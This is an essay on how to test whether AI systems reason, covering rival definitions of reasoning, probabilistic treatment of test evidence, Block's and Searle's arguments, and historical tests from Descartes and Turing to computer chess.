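# Tests of machine reasoning that skeptics and proponents could both accept

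## What the dispute is about and what a fair test requires

Researchers in computer science, psychology and philosophy disagree about whether artificial intelligence systems reason. In the ordinary sense, to reason is to reach a conclusion through intermediate steps that support it, but there are rival definitions, and they account for some of the disagreement. The dispute has lasted partly because the researchers also disagree about what would settle it. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) points out that the answer affects what people can trust AI to do and how closely they have to supervise it.

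The evidence since 2025 has been mixed. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in leading models once puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi grew past a certain size. That same summer, a model of the same general kind from Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Two mathematics organizations, including the developer of Lean, the language in which he wrote the proof, confirmed it the next day, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, but the argument about machine reasoning continued.

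### Language models, chains of thought and reasoning models

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train it on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. The basic training objective does not include logic, so if the output is logical, it is because logical patterns in the training text helped with prediction.

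A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. In 2022 researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and arithmetic if the prompt contained worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. A plausible explanation is that one run of the network performs a limited amount of computation, however hard the question, and writing lets the model get around this limit. As Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, the model records a partial result, reads it back on the next run, and can continue for as many steps as the problem needs. The term "reasoning" came into use along with the technique. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) traces how a 2022 paper first put the word in scare quotes, as a name for producing text before a solution, and then dropped the quotation marks in its title.

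A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps without being told to. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes the usual training method. The model first learns to imitate worked solutions. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems and each attempt earns a score that makes successful approaches more likely next time. In mathematics and programming, a computer can supply the score by checking the answer or running the code. Whether the written steps reflect what actually produced the answer is a separate question, which researchers call faithfulness.

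### Four positions

People who doubt that AI reasons doubt different things. Capability skeptics, such as Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of the field, hold that current AI cannot do certain tasks that need reasoning. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but added that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge had steered the work for months, and he and Claude had relied on a library of over two million lines of formalized mathematics that has no counterpart in medicine or business. A claim like this can be refuted, in this case by a model that proves something comparable from a one-line prompt.

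A process skeptic accepts the results but denies that reasoning produced them. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University offers a working hypothesis he calls "approximate retrieval". He suggests that the model assembles an answer from similar material in its training data, and that its chain of thought works like mumbling to jog one's memory, which may help even if the words aren't an argument. He places this process somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching.

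An in-principle skeptic holds that no performance by such a machine could amount to reasoning. Højer (2025) comes close to this position in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. He treats a language model as a Markov kernel, a fixed rule that assigns probabilities to what comes next after any stretch of text. On this view, output that looks logical reflects regularities in the training data. He proposes measures of logical consistency, such as how little the model's predictions shift when someone rewords a problem without changing its logic. But a good score, he writes, "would do no more than illustrate the stability" of the kernel. He is writing about language models of the present type, and he prefers to call what they do inference.

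Proponents hold that current AI systems do reason. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He was referring to the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry that one of the company's reasoning models solved in May 2026. Kempt and Lavie make the more guarded argument that imitating the process of thinking aloud, testing the results and revising them is a form of reasoning, even though it lacks grounding in the world and fails in odd places. Proponents who share this view can accept the Apple result, because they already hold that such reasoning is brittle.

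The same result can therefore persuade one of these people and not another. The unit distance solution refutes any capability skeptic who had said that models could not solve open research problems. Kambhampati responded, "We are in wondrous times", but kept his hypothesis, which was never about whether the answers were right. An experiment showing that the written steps play no part in the answer would support his hypothesis but not the capability skeptic's claim. Bubeck dismisses the Apple findings as the product of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Some objections are separate from these disputes. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people ideas they can grasp and share, and checking the code again would not answer that objection.

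### What a criterion has to specify

An operational criterion is a stated observation that counts as evidence for or against reasoning. It needs five parts: a task, the conditions under which the system attempts it, a threshold for success, a comparison group, and a judge.

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes an Olympiad result with a defined task, working conditions, threshold, comparison group and judges. The task was the competition's six problems. The model worked from the official wording within the 4.5-hour limit, whereas a year earlier Google DeepMind's systems had needed experts to translate the problems into formal code, and then two to three days of computation. The threshold was a gold-medal score, which the model reached with 35 points out of 42. The comparison group was the student contestants,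 about 8% of whom win gold. The competition's own coordinators marked the solutions as they would a student's. They reviewed only the solutions, not the system or its methods, so the result is good evidence of what the model can produce but does not address Kambhampati's question.

Readers most easily miss the conditions under which a test was run. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine recent models and concluded that they respond to how problems look rather than to what the problems require. All nine ran without their extended reasoning mode. In one case the researchers switched it off because the responses kept timing out. The finding may well hold for models that answer immediately, but it is weak evidence about what the same models do when they write out a chain of thought first.

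A criterion can also be necessary, sufficient, both or neither. A necessary criterion is one that anything that reasons must meet. One example is that an answer should not change when someone renames the people in a word problem. Failing this test counts against a system, but passing it proves little, because a pocket calculator's answers don't depend on names either. A sufficient criterion is one that only a reasoner could meet, such as solving an open problem in geometry. Passing is then decisive, but failing may mean nothing, since most people who reason well have never solved such a problem. Skeptics and proponents often talk past each other because they confuse the two kinds of criterion, as when a skeptic cites a failure on a test that was at best sufficient, or a proponent cites a pass on one that was only necessary.

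Even a well-built test measures performance on a given day, which can differ from ability. Psychologists have separated the two since the linguist Noam Chomsky did so in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives two standard examples of the difference: a student who cheats passes without knowing the subject, and a student who panics fails despite knowing it. It adds that researchers who study language models almost always worry about the first case and seldom about the second. But models can also fail despite knowing the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows which answer is right, in the sense of giving it the higher probability, but cannot write in the format the test demands. It also notes that human participants often get instructions and practice trials while models get neither.

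The error can go in either direction within one study. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave models grid puzzles and asked for the rule behind each answer. Accuracy alone overstated the models' grasp of the intended ideas when the puzzles came as text, and understated it when they came as images. *Just aware enough* (2026) includes a definition from Harding and Sharadin that tries to handle such errors: a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Opponents would then argue about which conditions are suitable, but they can at least write those conditions down.

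A model can pass a reasoning test without reasoning in two main ways, through shortcuts and through contamination. A shortcut is a cue or rule that gives right answers without the ability the test was meant to measure. Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish this from a milder form, in which the training data contain many problems of the same type but none of the test items. Someone who has seen ten thousand school word problems can probably do the next one by habit, while someone who has seen only three may have to work it out.

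### How far a result should move anyone

A pass is weak evidence of reasoning if systems that use shortcuts often pass too. Suppose a system either reasons or uses shortcuts, and an observer considers the two equally likely. Suppose also that reasoners pass a certain test 90% of the time and shortcut-users pass it 60% of the time. Out of 100 systems of each kind, 90 reasoners and 60 shortcut-users would pass, so a pass raises the probability of reasoning only from 50% to 60% (90 of 150). A failure changes the probability more, lowering it to 20%, because 10 reasoners and 40 shortcut-users would fail.

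Now suppose a test is harder to fake, and shortcut-users pass it only 5% of the time. Reasoners account for 90 passes and shortcut-users for 5, so a pass raises the probability that a system reasons to about 95%. Reasoners account for 10 failures and shortcut-users for 95, so a failure lowers it to just under 10%. Reasoners do no better on this test than on the other one, so its results are stronger evidence only because fewer shortcut-users pass.

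Many weak tests can substitute for a strong one only if they are independent. About seven passes on independent tests of the 60% kind would match one pass on the 5% kind. But benchmarks may not be independent, because a shortcut that works on one may well work on the next.

The horse Clever Hans is the classic case of repairing a weak test. In 1904 Germans hailed him as a thinking animal because he tapped out the answers to sums. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* how the psychologist Oscar Pfungst tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answer or whose faces were hidden. Hans failed, because he had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping. In the original shows, a horse that could read faces would have passed nearly every time, just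 like a horse that could add, so passing was almost no evidence that Hans could add. A horse that could add would still have passed Pfungst's tests. Mitchell thinks AI researchers do far too little of this kind of checking for other explanations.

Such a test can work even if the two sides start from different beliefs. The table gives the probability that the machine is reasoning, after each result, for a skeptic who starts at 10%, an undecided observer who starts at 50% and a proponent who starts at 90%.

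| Belief before the test | Shortcut-users pass 60%: after a pass | after a failure | Shortcut-users pass 5%: after a pass | after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 3% | 67% | 1% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 95% | 10% |
| 90% | 93% | 69% | 99% | 49% |

Passing the hard-to-fake test moves the skeptic from thinking the machine probably doesn't reason to thinking it probably does, and failing it leaves the proponent about 50% confident that it does. No result can change the mind of strict in-principle skeptics, because they start with a probability of exactly zero.

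Opponents do have to agree, before the test, on how likely each hypothesis makes each result. Suppose two observers both start at even odds that a machine reasons, but one thinks a machine using shortcuts would pass 5% of the time and the other thinks 60%. If the machine passes, the first becomes 95% confident that it reasons and the second only 60%, though neither has made an arithmetic mistake. Something like this probably explains how the mathematical results were received, because Kambhampati expects retrieval to do well in fields where a computer can check the answers during training. If the observers name their rates only after seeing the result, each can choose the figure that protects his view.

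Agreeing beforehand also prevents one-sided use of evidence. If a failure would lower someone's confidence that a system reasons, a pass has to raise it, at least slightly. Højer cites models' logical inconsistencies to support his view but discounts any consistency they might show. He could fairly reply that his case rests on how the models work and that the failures only illustrate it, but then the failures should not persuade anyone else either.

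Researchers can estimate the shortcut-user's rate by building a system that has only the shortcut and giving it the test. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a similar approach to show that non-cognitive systems can match a given performance. To estimate the reasoner's rate, researchers can test people, though people are an imperfect stand-in. A harder problem is that real systems may reason on one question and retrieve the answer to the next. If so, the hypotheses have to be about particular tasks.

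Researchers have altered familiar problems and set tasks unlike anything in the training data, looking for tests that a model relying on shortcuts would fail. Others have examined the model's written chain of thought or the computations inside the network that produce an answer. Research problems solved by a model are a different kind of evidence, because no one had an answer for it to copy.

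## Theoretical arguments about what any test could show

Skeptics and proponents can agree in advance on how to interpret a test only if they have said what they mean by reasoning, and a label can hide the fact that they haven't. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained about researchers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He wrote that such a researcher is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, especially himself. In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reprints, he suggested renaming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it did some part of understanding.

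The term "reasoning model" can be treated the same way. Højer notes that Alibaba's Qwen models write their intermediate text between tags labeled "think". If Alibaba had used the label G0034 throughout training, the models would presumably answer just as well, and anyone who wanted to call the text thinking would need evidence besides the label. The evidence they would cite depends on how they define reasoning.

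### Definitions and the observations they call for

The simplest definition of reasoning requires each step to follow from the ones before it. A logician can check this on paper, and in mathematics a program such as Lean can check it automatically. But a system can produce valid steps by accident. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, demonstrated this with base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Suppose a prompt states that if Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner, and that Ann had lunch. A model could reach the right conclusion by picking the name that has appeared only once and copying whatever followed it earlier. This produces "Sam made dinner", which is valid. But if the second premise is that Sam made dinner, the same procedure produces "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow, since Sam may also make dinner when Ann hasn't had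 lunch.

Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts of each kind. Most models completed most prompts as the copying habits predict, whether or not the conclusion was valid. So a test of valid steps needs to mix valid and invalid problems, and a system that reasons should treat the two differently.

They also conclude, more strongly, that prompting a base model is a poor way to find out whether it reasons at all. Its training rewarded plausible text, and good textbooks include wrong answers on purpose to explain common mistakes, so a wrong answer may not be a failed attempt at a right one. Taken alone, this argument rules out almost no result, because it treats a valid conclusion as a coincidence and doesn't count a fallacy as an error. A few models gave the valid conclusion much more often than the fallacy. The paper counts them as further support because their other answers were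 mostly garbled copies, such as "Ann had dinner". That is a fair reading of those answers, but the paper names no pattern of answers from a base model that would have counted as reasoning.

Chan and colleagues still accept tests of models that have learned to follow instructions, and they would accept tests of a base model if the researcher could show that it was trying to answer. Their objection restricts the conditions of the test but leaves its result open. It most weakens studies that used only base models, including several that searched for the circuits behind reasoning.

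Under a second definition, reasoning means following general rules. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) explain this using the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between computations that depend on their particular content and those that work the same way whatever the content. A model that writes "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" is doing the first kind. The rule that takes "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q" is an example of the second, since it applies equally to cats and to interest rates. Evidence of reasoning in this sense would be performance that holds up when the subject changes, ideally along with a mechanism inside the network that handles any subject. Millière and Buckner describe a small network that learned to trace variables through computer programs. It used shallow tricks at first, but eventually learned a procedure that did not depend on which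 variables or values it was given.

A test that required reasoners to ignore content completely would be too strict, since people don't meet that standard. They accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable, and language models show the same bias. A fair threshold would have to come from human scores. Philosophers also disagree about what the definition of reasoning should require. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum describe a kind of inference that requires representations with sentence-like parts and a rule of logic. Buckner's minimum requires neither, because he wants to include animals, which may reason with something more like mental maps. A general procedure that worked on map-like representations would therefore count as reasoning by Buckner's standard, but not as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's kind of inference.

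Other philosophers define reasoning as responsiveness to reasons. A weak form of this is easy to test. A researcher withdraws a premise and checks whether the system gives up the conclusion, then withdraws an irrelevant statement and checks whether it keeps the conclusion. Paul Boghossian's "taking condition" is much more demanding because it requires the reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion. A model might name the right premise when asked why it drew a conclusion, but a defender of the condition can reply that writing such a sentence is not the same as taking the premise to be a reason. Until the defender says what would be evidence of taking, no observation can show whether a model meets the condition.

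Millière and Buckner point out that accounts of this kind often presuppose beliefs, so if language models have no beliefs, they can't reason. The dispute then becomes whether models have beliefs, and for that there is a proposed test. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein would count an internal state as belief-like if it tracks the truth, is consistent, can be read in the same way across subjects, and guides what the model writes. Existing methods for detecting beliefs don't meet this standard. Detectors that had learned to pick out true statements from a network's activity did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The taking condition therefore has no working test for now. Many philosophers reject the condition anyway, because it would exclude unconscious reasoning and most of what animals do.

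Reasoning can also mean searching through possible states, as a chess player does when thinking several moves ahead. A researcher could test a game-playing network for this by altering its internal representation of a future position and checking whether its current move changes. Millière and Buckner discuss a network trained on records of the board game Othello, which formed an internal map of the board and used it to choose legal moves. They find no evidence that it plays out future moves, but they cite a chess network that does look several moves ahead. This definition of reasoning is clear and testable, but broad. Ordinary chess programs have searched this way for decades, so a skeptic who accepts it has already granted that some machines reason.

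The least demanding definition of reasoning is based only on a system's conclusions. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, counts a system as reasoning if it regularly draws reasonable inferences across many subjects and does more than repeat what it has memorized. He means drawing inferences "in the mechanical sense of spitting them out", and says that critics who require mental states use the word differently. His definition excludes an imagined fluent idiot that, when asked why American states have different birds as mascots, replies that birds build nests in many states. But applying the definition requires a judge both sides accept. When Rothschild asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg, it answered that the roll would move downhill and perhaps fall off. He calls this cogent, but a stricter judge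 might object that a roll standing on its end would probably stay where it was.

### Block's table and Searle's room

Some philosophers argue that no amount of good behavior could be enough. In 1981 Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, defended the view that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He was arguing against the idea behind Turing's imitation game, that the capacity to converse sensibly is all there is to intelligence. His argument can be set out in four steps:

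1. If the capacity to converse sensibly is all there is to intelligence, any two systems with the same capacity are equally intelligent.
2. A machine could have that capacity by looking up replies. Its programmers would list every sensible conversation up to a certain length, and at each turn the machine would find a listed conversation that began like the present one and print the next line.
3. The machine would not be intelligent, because its programmers did all the thinking.
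4. So intelligence depends on something besides the capacity to converse, namely the kind of processing inside.

One objection to Block's lookup table is that nobody could build it. If a conversation ran to 100 words and each word had ten sensible continuations, the table would need 10<sup>100</sup> entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block could accept this, because his claim is about the concept of intelligence, and a merely possible machine is enough to support it. But a table that fits on real hardware would soon run out of replies in a long and unpredictable conversation, so passing such a test is strong evidence, though not proof, that a real machine isn't a lookup table. Language models are not lookup tables. Millière and Buckner cite studies showing that models produce text absent from their training data and can memorize only a limited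 amount.

A philosophical reply denies the third step, or at least the reason for it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behavior shows its lack of intelligence, and that its inner process is irrelevant. Block's case would then give no reason to look inside a machine, whereas if Block is right, it gives both a reason to look and an idea of what to look for. A follower of Block can therefore accept a test, provided it includes evidence about the network's computations.

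John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, reached a more sweeping conclusion with the Chinese room. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, and the characters are "just so many meaningless squiggles" to him. By following the rules he produces written answers as good as a native speaker's. The argument runs as follows:

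1. In following the rulebook, Searle carries out the same program that a computer would.
2. His answers are as good as those of someone who understands Chinese.
3. He doesn't understand any Chinese.
4. So carrying out a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle calls what is missing intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something. He takes it as an empirical fact that brains produce intentionality through their causal features. He infers from this and the fourth step that a machine with intentionality would need causal powers equal to the brain's, which no program can supply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he meant to show that digital computers cannot understand language or think, now or in the future.

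Two of the six replies in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* bear directly on testing. One is the systems reply. Its defenders accept that Searle doesn't understand Chinese, but argue that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system may understand it. Searle answered by imagining that he memorized the rulebook and worked outdoors, so that he became the whole system. He thinks he would still not understand a word. Defenders can say that a person who had memorized so much might be running a second system that understands Chinese, without having access to it. Both sides rely on intuition here, and the room would give the same answers whichever side was right.

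The other minds reply is that people judge each other by behavior too. Bram van Dijk (2025) develops a version of it in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, arguing that nobody outside the room could tell if a fluent Chinese speaker took Searle's place, so Searle's argument relies on "real" understanding without explaining it. Van Dijk follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that people attribute mental states because it helps them predict what others will do. For example, someone who sees a woman running toward a bus stop and supposes that she wants to catch the bus can predict that she will wave to the driver. Searle had already answered that he was asking what people attribute to each other when they attribute understanding, and that how they come to know it is a separate matter. This is a good answer about what understanding is, but it doesn't help a tester, because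 Searle offered no way to detect the relevant causal powers apart from their presence in brains.

Block and Searle both deny that behavior is enough, but evidence about a network's computations could satisfy Block and not Searle. To Searle, any computation, however sophisticated, is just more program. His argument is also about understanding, so someone could accept it and still agree with Rothschild that the room draws inferences in the mechanical sense.

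### Arguments from how language models work

Højer argues from how language models work. He surveys definitions of reasoning such as "thinking about something in a logical manner" and argues that they don't fit what transformers, the networks behind most language models, compute. He bases his Markov-kernel view on the fact that a transformer works from a limited stretch of text. This makes it a Markov process, whose next step depends only on its present state.

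Models are Markov processes, but that doesn't show they can't follow logic. Any computer with finite memory is a Markov process if its state includes everything in memory, even when it is running a program that proves theorems by applying rules of logic. The argument's remaining claim, that models lack reliable logical consistency, is testable.

Højer supplies two measures. The first is the shift in predictions under rewording, which should stay below some small number ε. The second is the probability the model gives to a conclusion that follows by a given rule, which should be at least 1 − δ for some small δ. The second measure needs fixing. When two different conclusions follow from the same premises, they can't both have a probability above one half, so even a perfect logician would fail. With that fixed, a critic and a proponent could agree on values of ε and δ and run the test. Højer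 plans related experiments on small networks with data whose logic he controls, but he would not count even a good result as reasoning.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, make a similar argument about abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to an explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. They hold that language models produce text that looks abductive because the models learned from text by people who reasoned that way. In one example, a model has to explain why Bob is unconscious beside a spilled cup of coffee. It suggests that he slipped or fainted, and judges slipping more plausible. Floridi and colleagues comment that the model doesn't know which is correct and is copying what a human investigator might say. But a human investigator with only those facts wouldn't know either,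 so the example can't distinguish real abduction from imitation.

Floridi and colleagues can explain several apparent signs of machine reasoning without giving up their position. If a model outperforms people, they reply that it may have seen many similar problems in training. If its explanations become harder to tell from human ones, they take this as better imitation. If developers added an "abduction engine" to a future model, "it would only reinforce our point", because it would show that the model had needed one. They do make one prediction that a test could use: when a puzzle has a twist unlike any training example, people can adapt while the model may fail. Because they say only that the model "may" fail, its success would not contradict them, but a stated failure rate on a specified set of new puzzles would make the prediction testable. They also limit their claims to current models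 that work by predicting tokens, so they have not ruled out machine reasoning in general.

Some arguments of this kind infer that a model does nothing but predict tokens, because training rewarded it for predicting the next one. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy". Later training rewards other things, such as following instructions, and the goal of training doesn't fully describe what the trained model computes. Rejecting the inference doesn't show that models reason, and someone has to examine the trained model to find out whether it does.

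### The special-feature rule

A more cautious group of skeptics holds that good performance is no evidence of a mental ability unless the machine has a particular feature that the ability depends on. Bruce Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, finds this rule in several well-known arguments. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller require grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to, while Marcus requires symbolic representation that supports general rules. The rule is a sensible response to people's tendency to see minds too readily. In the 1960s, some people became attached to ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist.

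Rushing states the rule in terms of probability. Let H be the hypothesis that a machine has the ability, E the event that it passes a test, and A the presence of the special feature. The rule then amounts to four conditions:

1. A pass alone changes nothing: P(H | E) = P(H).
2. If the feature is present, a pass raises the probability of the ability: P(H | E, A) > P(H | A).
3. If the feature is absent, a failure lowers it: P(H | not E, not A) < P(H | not A).
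4. After a pass, learning that the feature is present raises it further: P(H | E, A) > P(H | E).

Together these imply that a machine that fails the test is more likely to have the special feature than one that passes. The hypothetical numbers below satisfy all four conditions.

| Result | Probability of the ability if the feature is present | If the feature is absent | Probability that the feature is present | Overall probability of the ability |
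|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 80% | 20% | 10% | 26% |
| Failure | 50% | 10% | 40% | 26% |

The overall probability of the ability is an average of its probabilities with and without the feature, weighted by how likely the feature is. In both cases, the ability is more probable after a pass than after a failure. The overall figure can stay the same only if a pass makes the feature less likely, here 10% instead of 40%. Rushing's example is a trash can, which by this logic becomes more likely to have grounding when it fails to answer questions. Skeptics who think the ability is impossible without the feature can put zeros in the column for the feature's absence, but they get the same result. Taken strictly, the rule is therefore incoherent for anyone who thinks the feature helps produce the behavior.

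The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick holds a milder view, that researchers can learn little from behavior until they know the mechanisms behind it. Rushing argues that this view leads either to nearly the same absurdity or to the belief that sophisticated behavior is commonplace, but his argument is weaker here. Suppose a skeptic thinks the ability requires the feature and gives a machine only a 2% chance of having the feature if it passes the test and a 1% chance if it fails. Suppose also that a machine with the feature has a 90% chance of having the ability if it passes and a 10% chance if it fails. The overall probability of the ability is then 1.8% after a pass and 0.1% after a failure. The absolute difference is small, and nothing absurd follows. But the skeptic still considers the ability 18 times as likely after a pass as after a failure, and a few more independent passes would make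 it hard to keep calling the evidence negligible.

Rushing recommends that researchers weigh behavior by their best theories of what causes it, and revise those theories when a machine does something they didn't expect. Melanie Mitchell wants AI researchers to borrow better tests from cognitive science, but Rushing objects that she doesn't ask cognitive scientists to change their theories in light of what the machines do. If a machine without symbolic representations passed every test that supposedly required them, one possible conclusion would be that reasoning doesn't require them.

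The skeptics Rushing criticizes often make claims that a test could refute. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and they gave examples, such as working out what a new piece of Java code does without running it. Such a system would refute the prediction by passing, as long as nobody declared the test insensitive only afterward.

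### Who can take part in a test

A position can be tested empirically if some possible result would count against it. Capability skeptics meet this condition once they name a task. Process skeptics who equate reasoning with general rules or with search also meet it, though they need evidence from inside the network as well as good answers. Defenders of the special-feature rule can meet it if they say how to detect the feature and accept behavior as some evidence. Højer and Floridi and colleagues make predictions about consistency and unfamiliar puzzles that could be tested, but they would first have to give up the replies that explain every success as imitation or stability.

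On Searle's view, no test could show that a program reasons. The same is true for anyone who holds the taking condition without saying how taking could be observed. They could still be right, since a claim about what a word means can be correct without being testable, but they can't cite a model's mistakes as evidence.

Some proponents also hold positions that no test could refute. A person who says that a model reasons because it writes a chain of thought has defined reasoning as a format, and no wrong answer could refute that. Someone who blames every failure on the prompt or the test conditions can't be persuaded by failures either. Van Dijk's position is more open to refutation than it may look, because attributing reasoning to a model would stop being useful if it led people to predict the wrong behavior. However, no discovery about the mechanism alone would count against it.

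Rothschild claims that only AI systems with extensive training on language reason well across many subjects, and he names results that would prove him wrong, such as a system with no training on language that learns new video games as fast as people do. His definition of reasoning commits him to less on whether language models reason at all, but evidence that their answers were close to memorized, or sensible in only a few subjects, would count against him.

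## Past tests of machine thought and what happened when machines passed them

Since at least the seventeenth century, people have named tasks that they believed no machine could do without thinking. Machines have now done several of them, and the people who had believed in these tests had to decide how to respond.

René Descartes described an early test in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He granted that a machine might utter words, or cry out when touched in a certain place, but held that it could never vary its words to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. He argued that reason works in every situation, whereas a machine would need a separate part for each one and could never have enough. In a later letter he called speech the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body, so he regarded this ability as enough to show thought. Chatbots now reply sensibly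 to almost anything. A follower of Descartes could still look for conversations in which they fail, but would need a new reason to expect failure, because a chatbot uses one network for all situations rather than a separate part for each.

### Turing's imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. A machine then takes the man's place. In the version most researchers use now, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. Turing conceded that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose, but said that this objection need not trouble us if a machine could play well. He therefore treated success as sufficient for practical purposes but not necessary. He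 considered the original question too meaningless to discuss, so he did not say that success would prove thought.

Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. He also expected that by 2000 people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

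Turing listed things people said a machine could never do, including learn from experience, use words properly, make mistakes, enjoy strawberries and cream, and do something really new. He thought people were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and built for one purpose. He said a machine playing the imitation game would make some mistakes deliberately. In his sample dialogue, the witness takes 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764, then gives an answer that is 100 too low.

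The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied by imagining an oral exam in which the interrogator asks the machine why its sonnet has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day". Teachers use these exams to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion", and Turing thought good enough answers would impress Jefferson.

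*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports a test with 284 people, some undergraduates and the rest paid online participants. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, then judged which was the human. Some models received a "persona" prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. The researchers also tested ELIZA, the 1960s therapist program, and later repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations.

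| Machine | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%. GPT-4.5 scored higher, so judges chose it as the human more often than they chose the people it competed with. Turing's forecast set a much lower mark of 30%, and ELIZA nearly reached it with the online participants, who chose it as the human 27% of the time.

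The result is poor evidence about reasoning because the interrogators seldom tested for it. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in about 12%. GPT-4.5 presumably reasons about as well with the persona as without it, yet the persona prompt doubled its score. Ben Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Many critics, including Block in 1981, had rejected it as a test of intelligence long before, so the result did not require them to change their position.

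### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the forecast in 1965, pointing out that no program could play even amateur chess. Two years later a program from MIT beat him, and he replied that he had only been describing the programs that existed in 1965. The chess master David Levy bet money against computers in 1968.

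In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter went further and in effect treated supreme skill at chess as sufficient evidence of general intelligence. He speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

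In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. "I used to think chess required thought", Hofstadter said in a New York Times story that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He now thought a program could bypass deep thinking at chess, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in 1997, as Friedel (2026) recalls in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*. Hofstadter had changed his mind a year earlier, though people sometimes connect his remark with the rematch.

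Others drew different conclusions from the 1996 match. Simon said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking." Searle compared Deep Blue to his pocket calculator and asked whether it worried about its next move.

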